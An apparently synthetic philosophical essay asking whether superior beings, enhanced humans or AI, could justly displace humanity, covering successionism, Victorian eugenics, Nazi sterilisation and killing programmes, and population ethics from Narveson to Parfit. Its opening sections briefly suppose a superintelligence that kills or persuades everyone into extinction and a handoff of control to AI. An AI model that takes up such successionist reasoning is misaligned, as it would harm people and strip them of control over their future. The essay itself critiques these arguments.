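# Could Superior Rational Agents Be Justified in Displacing Unenhanced Humans?

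## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Moral philosophers have long asked whether beings superior to humans could rightly take humanity's place, and in the 2020s the question has become actively debated among people who build artificial intelligence (AI). The superior beings might be people who have undergone enhancement, which means raising someone's capacities above their present or normal level by genetic, medical or machine means. They might also be AI systems, and successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, succeed humanity. Both cases involve displacement, which is any process by which one group loses population, resources or control of its future to another. Replacement is complete displacement, in which the losing group ceases to exist.

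Suppose there is a group of thirty thousand people whose parents all paid for genetic enhancement. By middle age they reason better than anyone else alive. They are also happier, by their own account and by every measure their doctors can think of. They then announce that the planet's farmland, energy and minerals would do more good if they controlled them, and that the other eight billion people should be displaced. The case is much the same with AI systems in place of the thirty thousand, except that someone would first have to find out whether the systems feel anything.

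The demand rests on three claims:

1. Superiority: the newcomers surpass unenhanced humans in some respect that matters.
2. Value: a world of newcomers would be better than a world of humans, or the newcomers have a higher moral status.
3. Entitlement: someone may therefore displace the humans.

A being can be superior to humans in reasoning without its existence having value. An AI system, for example, might reason better than every human and have no experiences. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, considers a superintelligence that kills everyone and has no moral worth, and whose intelligence does not make the planet it is left with any better. Even if the successors would live better lives, the harm done in the transition may outweigh the benefit. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*,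 develops an argument for genetically enhanced successors and then rejects it, partly because the two species would probably coexist for a time, and one might dominate the other or try to wipe it out. The successors might also never arrive, in which case several generations would have made sacrifices for nothing.

An outcome can be better without anyone being entitled to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that most moral philosophers outside the utilitarian tradition forbid killing one person to save several others, even though more people would be left alive. Torres compares two parties who think the Earth would be better with no humans on it: the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm, and the Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist group. Benatar accepts human extinction only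 if it happens because people stop having children, while the Gaia Liberation Front calls on a few radicals to exterminate everyone else.

For a strict utilitarian, this gap disappears. If the right act is whichever one has the best outcome, then creating a better world needs no further justification, provided it is still better after counting all the harms and losses of getting there. This helps explain why Rueda turns to classical utilitarianism when the argument has to establish a duty.

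An entitlement must also belong to someone. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller argues that humanity should one day make way for artificial creatures with better lives. But he rules out force and suicide, allows that people may have a right to natural children, and leaves open whether humanity would do wrong by declining. So even if Shiller is right about everything, the thirty thousand still have no claim to anyone's farmland, because being free to give something up doesn't entitle someone else to take it.

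### Superior at what?

"Superior" can refer to reasoning, moral conduct or the capacity for well-being, and arguments shift between these meanings. Shiller expects that artificial creatures could be rational, caring, loyal, wise, good-humoured and permanently healthy, all at once. This is a large assumption, which Shiller openly acknowledges. Biomedical enhancements improve particular traits rather than whole persons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) points out, and improving one trait can make another worse. A longer life may include a longer period of frailty, and greater altruism may weaken the skills needed to survive.

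The bioethicist John Harris argues that cognitive enhancement should reduce hostility to other races or sexualities, because such hostility rests on bad inferences and is not a brute reaction like the fear of snakes. Pocket's *the case for radically enhancing humanity* presents this argument along with an awkward reply, that a lack of intelligence is not what makes the ecoterrorist or the misguided ethicist dangerous. Harris may well be right about much everyday prejudice, but that would not show that the best reasoners will treat other people well.

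Well-being also doesn't reliably increase with reasoning ability. A dog may enjoy its life more than a logician does. Measuring the well-being of very different beings is harder than the doctors in the example suppose because, as Rueda notes, posthumans might come to value things that humans cannot care about.

Each kind of superiority supports a different kind of conclusion. A greater capacity for well-being bears on how good a world would be. Superior reasoning bears on moral status, if it bears on anything, and superior conduct bears on whom to trust with power. Proving that the newcomers reason better therefore doesn't show that their world would be happier.

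### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Utilitarians usually take this to mean that its interests count in the total along with everyone else's. Other philosophers speak of full moral status, which brings a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for another's good, or for art, justice or world peace. Some add that there are strong reasons to help it and treat it fairly. The presumption can give way when very many lives are at stake, though even then there is something to regret.

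Moral status is separate from how much someone has to lose. A young person loses far more by dying than an old one, yet on the usual view killing either is equally wrong, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, killing an unenhanced human may be no less wrong than killing an enhanced one, even if the enhanced have longer and happier lives ahead of them.

The best-known account of what gives a being full status is Immanuel Kant's, which bases it on autonomy, the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning. A rational agent is a being that can form aims, weigh reasons and act on them. On a threshold reading, everyone who has this capacity has the same status, however well or badly they use it. Unenhanced adults already have it, and having more of it gives the thirty thousand no higher status. On a scalar reading, more of the capacity brings more status. The thirty thousand would then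 have higher status than unenhanced humans, but cleverer humans would also have a stronger right to life than less clever ones, and most people will take that as a reason to give up the scalar reading.

Most of the properties proposed as grounds for moral status come in degrees, so a theorist has to justify both the property and the amount of it that suffices, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out. Anyone who sets a second threshold above the human level, and calls the beings beyond it post-persons, has to justify that threshold in the same way. A threshold set at sophisticated reasoning would also divide existing humans, because it excludes infants and people with severe cognitive impairments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no existing theory fully explains why these humans have full moral status while most animals do not.

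### Which world is better?

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and it does not by itself determine what anyone may do. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, identify a central dispute over whether the value of a world is just the sum of what each being in it contributes. On the total view it is, so a world of *N* people with an average well-being of *Q* has a value of *N* × *Q*. On the average view, the value of that world is *Q*, regardless of *N*.

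According to the online essay *Population Ethics*, person-affecting views standardly hold that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and worse only if it is worse for someone. Many who accept this add that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing, because there is nothing to compare existence with. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the resulting attitude: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

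Suppose that the only choice is who comes after us, and that this choice makes no difference to the lives of people now alive. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Humans follow | Enhanced people follow |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100 | 30 |
| Well-being of each | 10 | 30 |
| Total view | 1,000 (better) | 900 |
| Average view | 10 | 30 (better) |
| Person-affecting view | neither better nor worse | neither better nor worse |

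On the total view the humans win on headcount. It is a fragile win, because if the same land and energy could support 34 enhanced people the total would be 1,020 and the ranking would flip. This is why so much turns on the super-beneficiary, a being that gains far more well-being from the same resources than a human does; Robert Nozick's "utility monster" is the extreme example. On the average view headcount is irrelevant, which suits small elites very well: one supremely happy person beats ten billion who are a shade less happy. On the person-affecting view there is nothing to choose, since nobody appears in both columns. (The non-identity problem, the puzzle of whom a choice harms when it also settles who will exist, grows out of the same fact.)

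In a different version of the story, the 100 humans are already alive, halfway through lives worth 10 each, and the 30 enhanced people can exist only if the humans die today. If the humans live, the total is 1,000. If they are killed, they will have had 5 each, or 500 in all, and the newcomers add 900, which makes 1,400. The average also rises, from 10 to about 10.8. So the outcome with the killings ranks higher on both the total and the average view. On the person-affecting view it is worse, because 100 people lose half of what they would have had and no one gains, since the newcomers would have missed nothing if they had never existed. A difficulty for this view is that, by the same reasoning, creating someone whose whole life is agony makes nothing worse.

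A defender of the total view can still condemn the massacre, but only by appealing to something outside the ranking, such as the presumption against killing that comes with full moral status.

### How one group can displace another

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Very different processes can lead to the same condition, and not every displacement leads to extinction.

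Killing cuts lives short, and nearly everyone agrees that this is bad whatever comes after.

Forced sterilisation wrongs its victims even if they live long, comfortable lives, because it violates their bodies and their choice about having children. The twentieth-century eugenics movement, which set out to breed better people, worked largely through reproductive controls and inducements.

A voluntary decline in births could produce the same population figures. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that the species dies out over 120 years. People who think extinction is bad only because of how it happens have grounds to object if the superintelligence manipulated everyone, but not if its arguments were good and the choice was free. Others also count the lost future. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have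 children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", but he was not considering a world where happier beings replace humans, which on the total view could make up for the loss.

People who lose only political control are still alive, still have their children, and may be richer than before. A deliberate transfer of control over society to AI systems (a handoff) could take this form. The objection is that people no longer decide how their society is run, and treating them well does not resolve it.

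Displacement could also happen through the transformation of existing people and their descendants. Rueda describes heritable genetic changes that build up until the altered population can no longer interbreed with the unaltered one. *Homo sapiens* could end this way without anyone dying early. If each step is freely chosen and each person gains from it, it is not obvious who has grounds for complaint, though parents who enhance their children only because everyone else is doing it might.

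Judging one of these forms of displacement does not settle the others, because the people affected have different complaints and in some cases may have none. Someone can approve of people freely choosing not to have children without approving of forced sterilisation. The forms also overlap in practice. A group that has lost its land and its say over the law may have fewer children because it cannot afford them, and it would be hard to call that decline voluntary.

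The word "extinction" is also ambiguous. Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, where *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, from final extinction, where it also leaves no successors. Replacement would be terminal but not final extinction. Whether it would count as the end of humanity depends on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, shows that philosophers use the term both for the species and for its capacities, such as reasoning, art and science. In the second sense, humanity could continue without any humans. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die in any case, and that extinction seems different because no one survives them. Two people can therefore both say that they want to prevent human extinction while one of them works to bring about the replacement that the other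 fears.

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can correct it any longer. Displacement makes lock-in easier, though a human dictatorship with good enough surveillance might achieve it without displacing anyone. Suppose the thirty thousand are wrong about what makes a life go well, perhaps because they designed the tests themselves. As long as unenhanced humans hold land and votes, someone has a motive to point out the mistake and some means of correcting it. After a replacement, the people with the strongest motive are gone. For similar reasons, some writers on enhancement distrust any official list of human virtues. They have in mind earlier religious and political attempts to impose an ideal, and would rather leave people free to revise their ideals through argument and democratic deliberation. Rueda cites a related warning from the philosopher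 Jonathan Glover that we should not plan utopias for later generations, because they are unlikely to share our values.

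## 1863–1945: Superiority as a licence to displace others

The thirty thousand imaginary enhanced people in the earlier example make an old demand. Scientists in Victorian Britain made it about real human groups and meant it as practical advice.

In *Africa For The Chinese*, a June 1873 letter to *The Times*, the statistician Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, urged Britain to encourage Chinese settlement along the East African coast. He expected the settlers to multiply until they supplanted the Africans already there. He considered the Chinese industrious, thrifty and good at organising themselves, and thought the average African could not keep up a civilisation without outside help. He saw history as a long series of displacements, "each by a worthier successor, and humanity gains thereby", and believed "the whole civilized world" would gain immensely from this one. Under his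 plan, which involved no war, the settlers would receive free or nearly free land and have more children than their neighbours.

Galton answered that people who recoiled from the gradual extinction of a race were mostly confusing the race with the individuals in it. That answer might work for a people who freely stopped having children, but Galton's settlers were to have land where other people already lived. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty*, Galton (1883) even claimed that natural selection is good for the creatures that die young, because they are better off "during their brief career" than if they had been born still less suited to their surroundings. This comparison does not address a creature's objection to dying.

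The same book introduced the word "eugenics". In *Eugenics*, a lecture to the Sociological Society in London, Galton (1904) defined it as the science of everything that improves a race's inborn qualities. Its aim was to get the "useful classes" to have more than their share of children. He said people could do quickly and kindly what nature did "blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly".

Karl Pearson, who chaired that meeting, was professor of applied mathematics at University College London. In November 1900, while Britain was fighting the Boers in South Africa, he gave a lecture in Newcastle, *National Life from the Standpoint of Science*, which sets out the argument in full:

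1. Parents pass on their abilities, vices and diseases in predictable proportions, and no amount of education changes the stock.
2. A population therefore improves only if its better stocks have more children than its worse ones.
3. Among races, war and competition do the selecting. Pearson thought that high civilisation had arisen in "one way, and one way only", through the struggle of race with race and the survival of the fitter.
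4. When a superior race settles alongside an inferior one, the struggle stops and both deteriorate.
5. The superior race should therefore either stay away or "completely drive out the inferior race".

Pearson's main example was North America. He admitted that the struggle there had been painful and even terrible, but held that the good had far outweighed the evil. He concluded that dead peoples were the "stepping-stones" to the intellectual and emotional life of his own day. The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1919) National Life from the Standpoint of Science* lists printings of the lecture in 1901 and 1905 and a Cambridge reissue in 1919.

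### Machines and altered humans

Writers were already applying the idea to successors who were not human, or not quite. *Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies at least three authors of the period who wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve, including Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand in the early 1860s. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, Butler argued that people breed machines much as nature breeds animals, by keeping the useful ones. He predicted that machines would overtake their makers as they learned to regulate themselves, and that humans would become "the inferior race" in both power and self-control. The machines would feel no greed, jealousy or guilt. He thought humans would be to them what dogs and horses are to us, and would probably live better than in their present "wild state".

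Butler then called for war to the death against every machine. The letter is playful (a footnote traces the evolutionary decline of the knob under a tobacco pipe), but it separates superiority from the right to displace others, which Pearson conflates. Butler grants that the machines will be superior and that people may be happier under them, and still refuses to hand over the Earth. He also notices that the machines' promised kindness depends on their needing us to build, feed and repair them, which is reassuring only until they can reproduce by themselves.

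The physicist J. D. Bernal was more serious. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he imagined scientists and like-minded technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, mechanising their bodies and colonising space. He gave this scenario about an even chance of happening. He argued that past aristocracies fell or were imitated because they differed only superficially from everyone else, whereas physical alteration would create a real barrier between altered and unaltered humans. The unaltered majority, comfortable and kept docile by applied psychology, might not notice what was happening until it was too late to object.

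Bernal saw two forces working against a split. Science depends on outsiders for technical labour and for recruits, since nobody can tell which infants will become geniuses. Scientists also feel that they belong with everyone else, and would be shocked at the suggestion of abandoning most of mankind. He expected both forces to weaken. After that, "the humanity that counts" might move on together and leave behind those "too stupid or too stubborn to change". If the Earth could not hold both groups, the better organised would have to reduce the numbers of the rest "in self-defense", until the rest were no longer a serious inconvenience. In a gentler alternative, the altered would leave for space and manage the Earth as a human zoo, so skilfully that its inhabitants would not know they were in one.

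This is a forecast, and Bernal was visibly uneasy about it. But his phrase "the humanity that counts" makes the replacement of most humans sound like the progress of humanity, using the same ambiguity that Finneron-Burns finds in the word "humanity". He also uses "self-defense", which ordinarily means defence against an attack, for action against people who need only be in the way.

### What governments did

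Governments applied eugenics first to their own citizens. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and other American states followed. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom it had institutionalised as "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. Historians later found that the case rested on very poor evidence. Buck said that she had become pregnant through rape, and her daughter, the supposed third generation, later made her school's honour roll. Historians usually estimate that American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

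Germany moved faster. Hitler's government passed its sterilisation law in July 1933 and set up special courts to decide who had a hereditary defect. Historians estimate that doctors sterilised about 400,000 people. In 1939 the regime began killing disabled children, then disabled adults. The organisers of the adult programme, known as T4, recorded gassing 70,273 people at six centres between January 1940 and August 1941. The killing continued by other means, and historians estimate the total deaths at around 250,000 or more. Some T4 staff went on to run death camps in occupied Poland, during the genocide in which Germany and its collaborators murdered six million Jews and, on most estimates, between 200,000 and 500,000 Roma and Sinti.

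Galton's eugenics does not by itself explain the Nazi genocide, because Nazi antisemitism had older and separate roots, and most countries with eugenics movements did not commit genocide. But the Nazis, like British and American eugenicists, ranked lives by their worth to the nation and treated those ranked lowest as a burden. Once officials accepted such a ranking, the people at the bottom depended on those officials' restraint in choosing methods.

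### From fitter to better

In evolutionary biology, "fitter" means roughly "more likely to leave descendants in a given environment" and isn't a term of praise. Pearson knew the biology well, yet he complained that in England the "feckless and improvident" had the largest families while the capable classes had small ones. The "feckless" were therefore fitter in the biological sense. To call them inferior, Pearson needed a measure of merit that did not come from natural selection.

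Pearson's own opening example has the same problem. The Boers had just beaten the British badly, yet he described them as a society far less highly developed than Britain, so winning does not show that the winner is better. Galton's letter to *The Times* contains a similar slip, since he remarked in passing that Africans had completely displaced the original inhabitants of the West Indies. If the displacer is always the worthier, he should have counted this as evidence of African merit, when it is really evidence of conquest and the slave trade.

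By 1904 Galton was more careful. In a lecture that year, he proposed leaving morals out of eugenics as far as possible, because the goodness of a character depends on the civilisation around it. He illustrated this with a fable in which the animals in a zoo try to agree on an absolute morality. Most vote for maternal affection, but the fish reject it and the cuckoo protests. They can all accept that it is better to be a healthy, vigorous and well-fitted specimen of one's own kind. This standard is sensible, but it gives no way to rank one kind above another or to decide whether one should displace another. Even so, Galton ended the lecture by hoping that "the fittest races" would represent humanity.

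### Who drew up the measure

In *Essays in Eugenics*, Galton (1909) tried to quantify merit. He assumed that "civic worth" follows a bell curve, as height does, and compared the curve with Charles Booth's survey of London, which sorted people largely by how much they earned and how regularly. After some regrouping, the two matched quite well. The curve predicted 89 people per thousand at each end. In the survey, criminals, loafers and the casually employed made up 94 per thousand, and everyone above the lower middle class made up 97. Galton took this as support for his scheme and called the lowest classes undesirable. But the match shows only that London had many people of middling income and fewer at the extremes. Galton simply assumed that income measures worth, which favoured people of independent means like himself. He also cited an actuarial estimate that the baby of an Essex labourer's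 wife was worth five pounds, and thought that a baby of the highest class would be worth thousands.

Galton's own table of inheritance gives a reason against breeding only from the top. It describes a model population of 10,000 fathers, in which like marries like and all couples are equally fertile. Of the 34 sons who reach the highest class, only 6 have fathers from that class. The other 28 have fathers from lower classes, including 3 from the class just above average. A eugenicist would stress that fathers in the highest class are far more likely to have such sons (6 sons out of 35, against 3 out of about 2,500 for the class just above average). But a country that got rid of everyone below the highest class would lose most of the next generation's most talented people. Darwin had raised a related doubt in an 1873 letter to Galton, asking how the families on a proposed register of good stock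 were to be "kept pure or superior".

Galton also judged the Chinese and Africans by different standards. He blamed the lying and servility he saw in the Chinese on an education that had cowed them, and predicted that freedom would cure these faults, but he treated the faults he saw in Africans as inborn. He had no evidence to justify the difference. He did not propose his own race as the settlers, because he thought the English unsuited to the tropics, but he expected every nation with commercial interests in the region to profit, and did not include Africans among the beneficiaries.

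### From better to entitled

Even if the measure had been fair and the newcomers really were better, Pearson's case for driving people out would still depend on weighing goods against evils, and he weighed them badly. On one side he put a great nation and its arts. On the other, he said, you have "only to put" the romantic sympathy for Native Americans that readers get from Cooper's novels and Longfellow's poems. He counted the feelings of white readers but left out the lives of the people who died. The Victorian Web criticises the vocabulary that made this omission easier. Pearson wrote of weeds in the garden of humanity, and Galton referred to people as animal stock at least twenty-six times in *Inquiries into Human Faculty*.

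Pearson also left out an alternative. He offered a choice between expulsion and a shared territory in which the races sink into being masters and servants. The obvious third option is to share the territory without making anyone a servant, and the supposedly superior party was the one who could have chosen it. *Galton's Demented Idea*, a blog post on the letter to *The Times*, similarly complains that Galton never considered that Chinese settlers and Africans might trade to their mutual benefit.

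Pearson might have replied that morality itself comes from the struggle. In his account, it began as the habits that held a tribe together, and it naturally weakens as it extends to other nations and races. This may be partly right as history, but it doesn't show that a stranger's life matters less. People care most about their own children, but that doesn't make it acceptable to rob other children. The reply also undermines his main argument, that the good outcome outweighed the suffering. If right conduct is only whatever keeps one's own tribe going, the displaced have as much reason to resist as the displacers have to advance, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to call the outcome good.

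Galton's argument was shorter. He said that because man has the power to improve the race, "it becomes his duty to work in that direction", just as it is a duty to help neighbours in misfortune. But the power to help a neighbour creates a duty because the neighbour needs and wants help, and Carrie Buck did not want to be sterilised.

### Old and liberal eugenics

Modern defenders of genetic enhancement have had to explain how their proposals differ from the old eugenics. *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (Sparrow, 2011) summarises their answer and then argues against it. They say the old eugenics was unscientific and coercive and pursued one ideal of perfection for the sake of the race. A liberal eugenics, they argue, would use good science to benefit individuals and leave parents free to decide whether and how to enhance their children, so people with different values would choose differently.

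Sparrow criticises John Harris and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who both argue that parents have a moral obligation to enhance their children. He replies that if parents should have the child with the best prospects, then in any environment there will nearly always be one best set of genes, and everyone ought to want it. That environment includes prejudice. A white boy can expect an easier life in a racist and sexist society, so in much of Europe, North America and Australia parents would be obliged to have tall white boys, probably blond and blue-eyed. Savulescu answers that we should fight injustice by social rather than genetic means. Sparrow responds that this sacrifices some of an individual child's welfare for a social goal, which the new eugenicists said they would never do.

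He thinks the voluntary part is shaky too. Harris and Savulescu oppose coercion because, they say, choosing one embryo over another harms nobody, since the child who is born would not otherwise have existed. But other people can be harmed. Where taxpayers support those who do badly, each unenhanced child costs them money. Or suppose a cheap genetic change gave partial resistance to a dangerous disease, but protected the community only if most parents used it. The case for requiring it would look much like the case for compulsory vaccination. This is uncomfortably close to Holmes's reasoning in *Buck v. Bell*, though a law that made parents choose a healthier embryo would still be very different from one that sterilised them.

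These arguments are strongest against people who believe in a duty to produce as much welfare as possible. Savulescu has since denied that his principle depends on such a theory. Sparrow is unconvinced, but allows that other liberals may answer the arguments better. Someone who claims only that parents *may* enhance their children, and that the state must not make them, avoids most of the objections. This position differs from Virginia's in 1927 because a couple who decline keep their fertility and their standing as citizens. It differs less clearly from Galton's, because he expected eugenics to work mostly through "Popular Opinion" and hoped that people would come to see unsuitable marriages as they saw marriages between cousins. Parents have a meaningful choice only if liberal eugenics is free of that social pressure as well as state coercion.

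The liberal defence also rules out Pearson's conclusion. It relies on people having rights over their bodies and families regardless of how they score, and unenhanced people have those rights too. An enhanced group could not appeal to liberal eugenics to claim its neighbours' land on grounds of merit. Such rights may not prevent displacement through competition, however. Sparrow expects the market to be a greater danger than religious conservatism, because once some parents enhance their children, others may have no real choice.

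## 1967–1984: Population ethics makes replacement a serious question

Between 1967 and 1984, several philosophers arrived at premises that seem to favour replacing people with happier ones, and they did so without ranking anyone by race or class. They were arguing about utilitarianism. If the amount of well-being is all that matters, they asked, must we have as many happy children as possible, and may someone kill a person and create another who will be just as happy?

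One set of invented numbers can illustrate the whole debate. The numbers measure only future well-being, so a person who dies today gets 0.

| Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 10 different people at 90 | 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 people at 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

### Making people happy

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that utilitarians have no duty to have children merely because the children would be happy. He held that every duty arises on someone's account, so anyone who appeals to the general happiness must be able to say whose happiness will increase. In his example, the king of Fervia announces that a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country, and that the general happiness of the Fervians will therefore rise. If there are ten Fervians at 50 and ten Martians at 90, the average rises to 70, but no Fervian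 is happier than before. Narveson thought that a birth, similarly, may benefit other people indirectly but does not make the child happier than before.

So if nobody in the table exists yet, Narveson sees no moral reason to create the ten at 90 for their own sake. If the ten at 50 are already alive and are killed to make room, they lose 500 and nobody benefits. He compares having children to making promises. We have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many as possible. The slogan about making people happy and making happy people comes from *Moral problems of population* (Narveson 1973), though Narveson later said it had also been his main point in 1967.

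Narveson also had an answer to the problem of creating someone whose whole life is agony. If our duty is to relieve anyone who suffers, we break it only when someone actually suffers and we have failed to help them. A couple who knowingly have a child doomed to constant pain therefore break this duty, while a couple who decline to have a happy child break no duty, since no child has been deprived. This works only if there is no matching duty to make everyone as happy as possible, and he thought there was none. Such a duty would condemn almost all parents, because hardly any child will be as happy as possible.

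Frick defends this asymmetry between happy and miserable lives at length in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). Pummer thinks every attempt to defend it has failed, and concludes in *Adding Happy People* that we have about as much reason to settle the galaxy with trillions of happy people as to prevent trillions of miserable lives. Carlsmith believes that creating someone with a wonderful life does something "incredibly significant and worthwhile" for that person, though *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule* (2021) leaves open how to weigh this against other things. If he is right, there is a reason to create the ten at 90, and the remaining question is how strong that reason is.

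The disagreement may be hard to resolve. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, but admitted that he did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson replied that this was a matter of taste, like wanting children. He applied the same reasoning to humanity as a whole and denied that a universe with people is morally better than one without. On his view, there is no reason to kill people and replace them with happier ones, but also little reason to mind if humans freely stop having children and leave no successors.

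### The utility monster

Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism. Suppose that each of the ten people's food and land is worth 50 to its owner and 90 to the monster. Giving the monster everything then raises the total from 500 to 900. Nozick took it to be obvious that nobody should do this, and that any theory which seems to require it is in trouble. (Writers on super-beneficiaries would later ask whether someone might actually build such a creature.)

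Narveson's point about possible people doesn't help here, because the monster already exists. It also gains, so a utilitarian who adds up only the gains and losses to existing beings will still feed the ten people to it. Refusing to count merely possible beings may give us a reason not to build the monster, but it doesn't protect us once someone has built it.

Nozick also asked whether it is all right to kill someone if you immediately substitute another person who will be as happy as the victim would have been. Total happiness and its distribution would be unchanged. A utilitarian might object that such killings would frighten everyone else, but a secret killing would frighten nobody. And if being replaced is no loss, it is hard to explain what people would be afraid of.

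His alternative was a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to a person however large the benefit to others. He considered what he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", on which people may sacrifice animals for a greater total benefit but may never sacrifice one another. He thought this was too simple, partly because it leaves open whether beings of a higher status could sacrifice people. Suppose visitors from another planet claim to have passed through fourteen stages of moral development beyond ours. They cannot explain these stages to us, but they say they are morally mature enough to see that they may sacrifice us to preserve their higher capacities.

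One moral rule forbids sacrificing a person for anyone, and another forbids it except for the sake of a higher being. Nozick pointed out that the two give the same verdict in every case people have actually faced, so we can't tell from our ordinary judgments about murder which one we accept. He left the question open, but observed that a later stage of development is not always a better one, since senility also comes after all the earlier stages. The visitors' own confidence is therefore weak evidence, particularly as they stand to benefit.

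### Singer's replaceable animals

Peter Singer accepted a version of the substitution that Nozick had offered as an objection, but only for some animals. According to McMahan (2025), he first did so in 1979, in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*. Singer (2011) restates the view in *Taking Life*, beginning with a joke by the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. People who eat bacon cause pigs to die but also cause pigs to exist. On the total view, no value is lost if a farmer painlessly kills a happy pig and breeds another that will be equally happy. It is as if animals were receptacles and the farmer had poured the contents of one into another, although Singer warns against taking this metaphor too seriously, since pleasure cannot exist apart from a being that feels it.

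He applies the argument only to beings that are conscious but not self-aware and whose lives are pleasant, which excludes factory-farmed animals. He also accepts that it must cover humans at the same mental level, including newborn babies, and this brought him years of public abuse.

Nozick would have objected even in the case of some animals. He described a couple who have an extra child to eat it at age three, and who point out that otherwise the child would never have lived. Once the child exists, it has claims against its parents, whatever their reason for creating it. Nozick thought that animals might have such claims too, though weaker ones.

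Singer exempts self-aware beings from replacement because they want to go on living. He relies on preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied and frustrated preferences as well as, or instead of, pleasure and pain. A being with no idea of its own future has no preference about that future to frustrate. For a self-aware being, "death inflicts a loss for which the birth of another is insufficient compensation". The boundary between self-aware beings and others is hard to draw. One of Singer's commentators observed that a cow walking towards greener grass already wants something it will get only if it stays alive.

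The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a more basic objection. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, the preferences of new people created to replace that person cannot. Singer replied that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He argued that a new preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only clears the debt. Killing the ten at 50 leaves ten debts outstanding, and satisfying the desires of the ten at 90 only clears the debts created with them.

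Singer recognised that this reply implies it would be better if none of us had been born, since everyone dies with some unsatisfied desires and every life therefore counts as a net loss. To avoid that conclusion, he added another kind of value, which good lives have independently of anyone's preferences. McMahan argues that this makes people replaceable again. If the good in a new life can outweigh the frustrated desires of the person who lives it, then the good in enough new lives can outweigh an existing person's desire not to die.

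Suppose that each thwarted desire to live counts as a loss of 100 on the scale in the table. Killing the ten people at 50 then loses 500 in well-being and 1,000 in thwarted desires, for a total of 1,500. Ten newcomers at 90 would add only 900, but seventeen would add 1,530, which is enough to outweigh the loss. Singer could say that no amount of other value outweighs a frustrated preference, but that again commits him to the view that nobody should have been born.

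McMahan answers with a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He does not think the constraint is absolute, but he expects that no proposal to replace someone would override it in practice. Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, so he has given up the premise his exemption depended on.

### Replacement without killing

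Even if the exemption works, it protects only a person's desire to go on living. Suppose the ten live out their lives at 50 each, and when each of them dies, a newcomer at 90 takes the place that a child at 50 would have taken. After one lifetime their kind is gone, although nobody has shortened a life.

Someone might reply that people want more than their own survival. Singer's examples of forward-looking desires include the desire to have children, and many people also want their families, languages and traditions to continue. A preference utilitarian should count these desires, which would weigh heavily against forced sterilisation and any change that most people opposed.

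Singer's exemption gives much less protection to unenhanced humans as a kind, however. Parents who want children may be delighted to have enhanced ones. A generation that grows up among the newcomers may not care whether there are any more unenhanced people, and then the end of the kind would frustrate no desire of theirs. Where people do care, other people's preferences may outweigh theirs. So the exemption protects the continuation of a kind only while its members want it to continue, and only in proportion to how much they want it.

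The other defences don't rule out this kind of replacement either. If the change is voluntary, it need not make anybody worse off, so it can pass Narveson's test. It also need not involve killing or using anybody, which Nozick's constraint forbids. Singer's impersonal value counts in its favour, since each newcomer's life contains 40 more than the life it replaces. People who object to a slow and voluntary replacement will need a reason other than the wrongness of killing.

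### Future people and a ruined planet

They could go back to Narveson and deny that the well-being of merely possible people gives us any reason to create them. In 1984 Derek Parfit showed how much they would have to give up by doing so. He argued that if a couple had conceived more than a month earlier or later, their child would have been a different person. A major policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two everyone in the community will be someone who would not have existed without it.

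Suppose a community can deplete its natural resources. People would live slightly better for two centuries, then much worse for many centuries, though their lives would still be worth living. In the table, depletion leads to ten people at 50 and conservation to ten different people at 90. The ten at 50 can't complain that depletion made them worse off, because they would never have been born if their ancestors had conserved the resources. Depletion seems clearly bad, but it is worse for no one. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

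Singer applies the case to climate change. We could go on burning fossil fuels and leave a document for the people of the twenty-third century, explaining that with a better policy they would not have existed. Most people will think this is a terrible excuse. But anyone who cares only about effects on particular people has to accept it, unless the later lives are not worth living. Narveson seems willing to accept it. Commenting on Singer's chapter, he doubted that climate change was such a threat, but said that if there were a problem of this kind, he was inclined to let each person do "as much or as little as he or she feels like doing".

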